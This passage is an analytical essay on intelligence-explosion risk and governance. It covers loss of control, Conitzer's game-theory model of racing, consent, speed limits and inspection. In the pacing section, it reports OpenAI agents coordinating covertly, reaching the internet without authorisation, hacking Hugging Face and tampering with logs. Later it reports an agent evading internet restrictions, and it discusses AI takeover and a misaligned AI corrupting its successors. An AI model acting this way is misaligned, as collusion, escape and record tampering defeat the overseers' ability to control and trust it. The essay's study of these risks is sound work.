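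Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and says the paper does not on its own support any particular policy. Critics think this disclaimer is too weak. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic imagines that everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death. The critic argues that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, even though it does little harm if only the wellbeing of existing people counts. A defender replies that governments spend much less on distant generations than on the comfort of current voters. That is true, but people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any.

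### Losing control

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is mainly about how an intelligence explosion would end. They argue that developers can't choose exactly what goals a trained neural network will have. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a reason to take control from people even if it didn't hate them, and it would be able to do so.

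*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that resources and continued operation could help an AI pursue some other goal. But it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist people who intervene. It is also harder to explain how AI could cause extinction than how it could cause a severe disaster, because people live in many places and some could adapt. This is a good reason to doubt claims that extinction is nearly certain, but it would not make a risk of, say, 10 per cent acceptable.

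Another reply, from Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that people who don't build AI systems daily underestimate how often neat stories about AI behaviour turn out wrong. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Haggstrom answers that if Amodei's experience gives him grounds for optimism, he should say concretely what they are. I think Haggstrom has the stronger argument, because if nobody can predict from first principles how AI will behave, nobody can predict that it will be safe either.

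In the same essay, Amodei acknowledges the risks of misaligned AI, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs, as well as risks nobody has thought of. According to Haggstrom, Amodei still insisted in that essay on pushing ahead, though he has since argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Speed makes these dangers worse by reducing the time to correct mistakes. Suppose it takes six months to discover that an AI system has a hidden flaw. If each generation takes a year to build, developers can fix the flaw before the next generation is finished. If each takes a month, the flawed system will already have helped build six successors. AI might also find flaws faster, but that helps only if people can trust the AI that does the checking.

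People could also survive and still lose control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people might live and prosper but never again have a meaningful say in the direction of civilisation. Bostrom's risk figures cover only extinction. He notes that the tolerable chance of a *misaligned* superintelligence could be even higher, plausibly up to 100 per cent on his assumptions, because such a system might not kill everyone. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake would reject that conclusion even if they accepted all his lifespan estimates.

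### Too many decisions at once

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about the pace of change even if AI remains under human control. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. In this version, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that deciding within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course.

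Technology would advance ten times as fast, while human thought and political institutions would keep their old pace. If they sped up equally, the faster pace would make no difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have to decide on issues such as new weapons, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space, with little chance to learn from their mistakes.

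The best counterargument is that AI could also advise the people making these decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this might help a lot, but some of the decisions will have to be made before trustworthy superintelligent advice is available. In particular, agreements to share power have to be in place before anyone has an overwhelming advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that faster progress would bring distinctive problems, not that it would be worse than ordinary progress.

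One of those problems is that whoever controls a superintelligence might use it to take over. An explosion probably increases this danger. When progress is steady, a company six months ahead has a modest advantage, but if AI progress speeds up tenfold, those six months could be worth five years. But Bostrom points out that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. A slower pace therefore spreads power only if it applies to governments too.

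### What do people imagine an explosion would produce?

In October 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, asked a group of people to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. One person refused to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others listed conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

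The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer was in the group. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, suggests that its members disagreed because they were picturing different outcomes, which he sorts into three levels:

1. AI is a much stronger version of what exists now. It breaks into computers and proves theorems easily, but affects the physical world only through the connections it already has.
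2. AI acts directly in the physical world, perhaps by running robot factories and building new ones. People can still understand its reasoning.
3. AI thinks about the world in terms that people can't grasp. Even if it wanted their opinion, they would not understand its plans well enough to give a useful one, just as a dog can't help its owner choose between moving to Japan and moving to Turkey.

Someone who expects the first level can reasonably ask for better computer security, including in automated laboratories. At the second level, those measures would leave robot factories and space probes unregulated. At the third, people might need to know how to align a mind whose concepts they don't share, and nobody knows whether they ever could. Conitzer doesn't say which level is most likely, and he doubts that many people have thought about it carefully. He is not convinced by those who think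 the third level is impossible because human intelligence can eventually understand anything.

The benefits also depend on the level. Better software alone won't rejuvenate eight billion people, so the 1,400-year lives Bostrom describes probably require at least the second level. It would be inconsistent to count benefits from the second level while preparing only for dangers from the first.

Some researchers hope to have AI do alignment research, which might keep people safe at any level. Conitzer welcomes AI's help but sees a problem with handing over all of the research. Building the AI that takes over would be people's last alignment work, so they would have to get it right without understanding what would follow. He wants people to think more clearly about the possible outcomes before they start. But Bostrom reckons that lives would be lost with every year spent on this. The third level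 may also stay unclear however long people study it.

### Who has agreed to the risk?

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon asks the patient before a risky operation, but a company that starts an intelligence explosion puts everyone at risk, including people who have never heard of it. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

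People who would die during a delay haven't agreed to the delay either, and a majority can't consent for the minority or for people not yet born. Any decision on this scale faces these difficulties, but they don't make it fair for a few executives to decide alone.

Haggstrom suspects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, but he cites no survey. Evidence about people's values is mixed. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* quotes a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants asked "in the most straightforward and unqualified way" did not think human extinction was uniquely bad. Their answers don't show whether they would accept a gamble with their own lives.

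The wording of a vote could decide the result. The same proposal could be put to voters as "Should AI cure ageing?" or as "Should we take a one in five chance that everyone dies, so that the survivors can live for centuries?" Voters would need to know both the benefit and the risk to make an informed choice, but experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. And if an explosion would lead to Conitzer's third level, nobody could explain to voters what they were agreeing to.

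## If an explosion were judged bad, could it be held back?

Unwillingness might not stop an intelligence explosion, though Chalmers thought that it or active prevention would be the most likely obstacle. AI developers could all be unwilling and still go ahead if each expects the others to. People often bring about things that almost none of them want. When the front row at a concert stands up, everyone behind has to stand too, and nobody sees better than when everyone was sitting.

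### Two players and a button

Conitzer models the problem as a game in which two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts it gains 1 unit, and the other player gains nothing. Each process also does *r* units of expected damage to both players. (This *r* measures risk and is unrelated to the returns parameter.) If both start and the damage adds up, each loses 2*r*. The table shows your payoffs, and the other player faces the same choice.

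| | The other starts | The other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| You refrain | −*r* | 0 |

Suppose *r* is 3/4. If the other player starts, you get −1/2 by starting and −3/4 by refraining. If the other player refrains, you get 1/4 by starting and 0 by refraining. Starting is therefore better for each player whatever the other does. So both start and get −1/2 each, when they could have had 0 if both had refrained. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

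The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Starting always changes your payoff by 1 − *r*, so you gain by starting whenever *r* is below 1. If both players start rather than neither, each player's payoff changes by 1 − 2*r*, so both are worse off when *r* is above 1/2. When *r* is 1/4, both start and both benefit. When *r* is 3/2, starting lowers your payoff whatever the other player does, so self-interest is enough to hold both back.

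Expected damage is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. If a player counts the catastrophe as a loss of 20 units, *r* is 3/4 at a probability of 3.75 per cent and 3/2 at 7.5 per cent. Experts disagree about the risk by far more than a factor of two, so they can also disagree about which game they are in.

Rivalry widens the range of *r* in which the players are trapped. If you lost half a unit when the other player succeeded, because you fell behind, your reason for starting would be just as strong as before. But both players would prefer mutual restraint whenever *r* was above 1/4.

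A second process may add no danger. This would be the case if recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Each player then gets 1 − *r* if both start. With *r* at 3/2, a player does better to refrain if the other refrains (0 rather than −1/2), but to start if the other starts (−1/2 rather than −3/2).

Conitzer compares this to two tenants sharing a house that may be made of extremely flammable material. Both like candles, but neither would light one if they lived there alone. If one is already burning candles, though, the other may as well enjoy some too, since doing so won't change whether the house catches fire. Conitzer thinks the tenants would get into this absurd position only by habit, for example if they had always burned tiny candles and carried on when the shops began to sell only large ones.

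He expects the truth to lie between the two extremes. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, and a flammable house when it is between 1 and 2. When *r* is above 2, neither player has any reason to start.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement needs penalties, because each player gains by breaking it even if the other keeps it. In the flammable house, trust is enough. If *r* is 3/2 and the damage is the same whether one or both players start, a player does better to refrain as long as they think the chance that the other will start is below one third. In either game, a player who puts *r* at 1/4 will start whatever the other does, and in the flammable house that gives a more worried player a reason to start too.

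The model also leaves out everyone who isn't a player. Two companies might both gain from an explosion that left the rest of the world worse off, so governments have a reason to be involved even when the companies face no dilemma.

### What people have asked for

The most direct proposal is a ban. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Such a ban would still allow AI to help with AI research, so someone would have to decide when the results were getting too close to superintelligence.

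An open letter in July 2026 was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, used the same phrase for his own plan that September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI is now speeding up its own development. The second is an incident in July, when OpenAI had roughly 1,200 agents working on hacking tests, supposedly isolated from one another. GovAI recounts that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

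His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
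3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei doesn't want companies to stop training models. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

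Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for the whole industry. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

The September paper from GovAI has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. According to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, they wrote in a personal capacity. They argue that an explosion is consistent with the existing evidence, but don't put an overall probability on it. Their main calculation uses estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for the returns parameter range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI research. With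 these estimates, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back.

This calculation is fragile. In two of the three fields, the 90 per cent interval includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. The average exponent for research labour (*λ* in Jones's equation) is 1.4, although models usually set it at 1 or below. With *λ* at 0.6 and the same returns parameter, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years. But the calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of AI researchers.

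The benefits the paper lists include medical cures and atom-by-atom manufacturing, which an explosion could bring forward by years or decades. It groups the risks under three headings:

- **Society can't keep up.** AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine.
- **People lose oversight.** As they do less of the research, they lose both the chance and the expertise to find mistakes, and a misaligned AI could corrupt the training of its successors.
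- **Checks on power fail.** A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals might attack first to prevent that.

The paper also gives reasons why the effects could be milder. For instance, AI might become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would leave more time to respond.

It sets three priorities for governments: finding out how far companies have automated their research, developing ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and preparing society for the effects. The second covers safety requirements for continued development, a limit on how fast capabilities advance, isolated computer networks for automated research, and the means to shut down particular experiments. The third includes emergency plans and safeguards against governments' own misuse of AI. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an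 "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were already investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of which caused no known harm.

IFP, an American think tank, would rather gain time by extending the United States' lead. It recommends tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and wants intelligence agencies to monitor other countries' computing power without relying on those countries to cooperate.

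### What a speed limit would need

Enforcing a limit on the speed of AI progress requires measuring that speed, and the existing measures are poor. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If the law allowed 1.5 times the earlier pace, the company could use the study to argue that it had complied, and the regulator could use the same study to argue that it hadn't.

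Governments could limit what goes into research instead. They can count chips more easily than they can measure capability. GovAI wants companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips that run automated researchers. But as software becomes more efficient, the same chips can do more research, so a fixed limit becomes weaker. A cap on chips would hold back the two hardware loops much better than the software loop, so regulators would also need to limit what automated researchers may do without human approval.

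Inspectors can deter violations without catching all of them. In Conitzer's Prisoner's Dilemma with *r* at 3/4, a player gains 1/4 by breaking an agreement. If a cheat who is caught loses 1 unit, players do better by keeping the agreement as long as inspectors catch more than one cheat in four. A less worried developer, who puts *r* at 1/4, gains 3/4 by cheating, so inspectors would have to watch more closely and catch more than three in four.

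Inspectors also have to be quick. If research ran at ten times its normal pace, two and a half years' worth of progress could happen between quarterly visits. This is the best argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would be permanently on site, as supervisors are at some banks. METR's visit to Anthropic shows that access is possible, but such visits may not reassure a rival, because the company removed much of the evidence before publication. Agreements between companies would probably need inspectors who can share their findings confidentially with the other signatories.

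Checking another country is harder still. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but an outsider seeing one can't tell whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to improve algorithms. GovAI therefore wants governments to develop verification tools before they need them, since an explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

### Has anyone held back so far?

Companies stopped some work in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the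 Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

These pauses show that companies can stop work despite competition. OpenAI halted expensive work though no law required it and no rival had promised to do the same. But each pause followed a failure in the company's own systems, and those with a known end lasted weeks. Pausing to fix a fault is easier than giving up a lead for a year. METR also found that progress at Anthropic sped up over a period that included these pauses.

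Withholding a release does even less to slow an explosion, because the software loop runs inside the company. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If they did only that, the models working on AI research would keep improving while outsiders saw less of them.

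The same companies are under pressure to grow. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a stock market listing and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion. It also says that Musk and Sam Altman backed pacing in general without endorsing Amodei's full plan, although Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself. An agreed limit may still be a good idea, but it would favor whoever was ahead when it began, which is a good reason not to let the leader write it.

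Governments have done little to control the speed of AI development. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto concludes that a slowdown isn't going to happen. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its measures could help outsiders see what companies are doing, but they don't limit how fast companies may develop AI.

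That month the United States also agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Amodei welcomed the channel. The agreement doesn't commit either country to slowing down, though they would need some such channel if they ever did agree to that. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, so Amodei's first step is under way, while the second and third remain proposals.

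### Could restraint do more harm than good?

If only careful developers slow down, a careless one may start an explosion first. In an example with invented figures, a careful company is six months ahead of a careless rival. An explosion it started now would have a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and another year of safety work would reduce that to 3 per cent. If the rival started one first, the chance would be 15 per cent. Waiting the full year then lowers the risk only if the chance of the rival waiting too is more than five in six. But whatever the rival does, the company can spend most of its six-month lead on safety work without being overtaken. The example counts against long pauses by one company alone, but not against an agreement that both sides can check.

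Many people make the same argument about China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States, and supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A longer lead allows a longer pause, but it also makes an agreement harder to reach, because the country being held back has reason to see pacing as a trick. Anyone who wants both the lead and the agreement therefore has to explain why China should sign. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers".

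Amodei similarly argues for staying in front because a leading company can get others to adopt safer practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's race to superintelligence makes others race too, and that a company could set an example on safety from second place. The objection is persuasive, particularly as Amodei concedes that companies that aren't leading can also influence others to some extent.

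If the leading AI developers held back, their followers would probably slow down too once they had caught up, because followers learn from the leaders' published methods and some train their own models on the leaders' outputs. This weakens the argument, which some people make, that restraint is futile because too many others can catch up. GovAI cites an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. But that gap measures how quickly followers catch up while the leaders are still advancing, not how quickly they would advance with nobody ahead of them.

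Delay also postpones cures, which Bostrom counts as a serious harm. The size of the harm depends on the kind of restraint. A limit that turned a one-year explosion into five years of fast progress would postpone cures far less than an indefinite ban would, and Amodei expects that progress under his plan would "still seem fast".

GovAI warns that a government could abuse the power to slow AI by using badly designed rules to hold back every company except a favourite. Rules that apply automatically above a published threshold, with compliance checked by independent auditors, would reduce that danger. Some danger would remain if the favourite were the government's own military project, which outside auditors may never get to see.

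Enforcement between countries carries the most serious risk. A state that threatened to attack a rival's data centres could start a war over an explosion that might never have happened. Doing nothing could also lead to war, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead may attack to prevent it. GovAI wants governments to work out in advance whether and how they would deter a rival's automated research, and to rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games.
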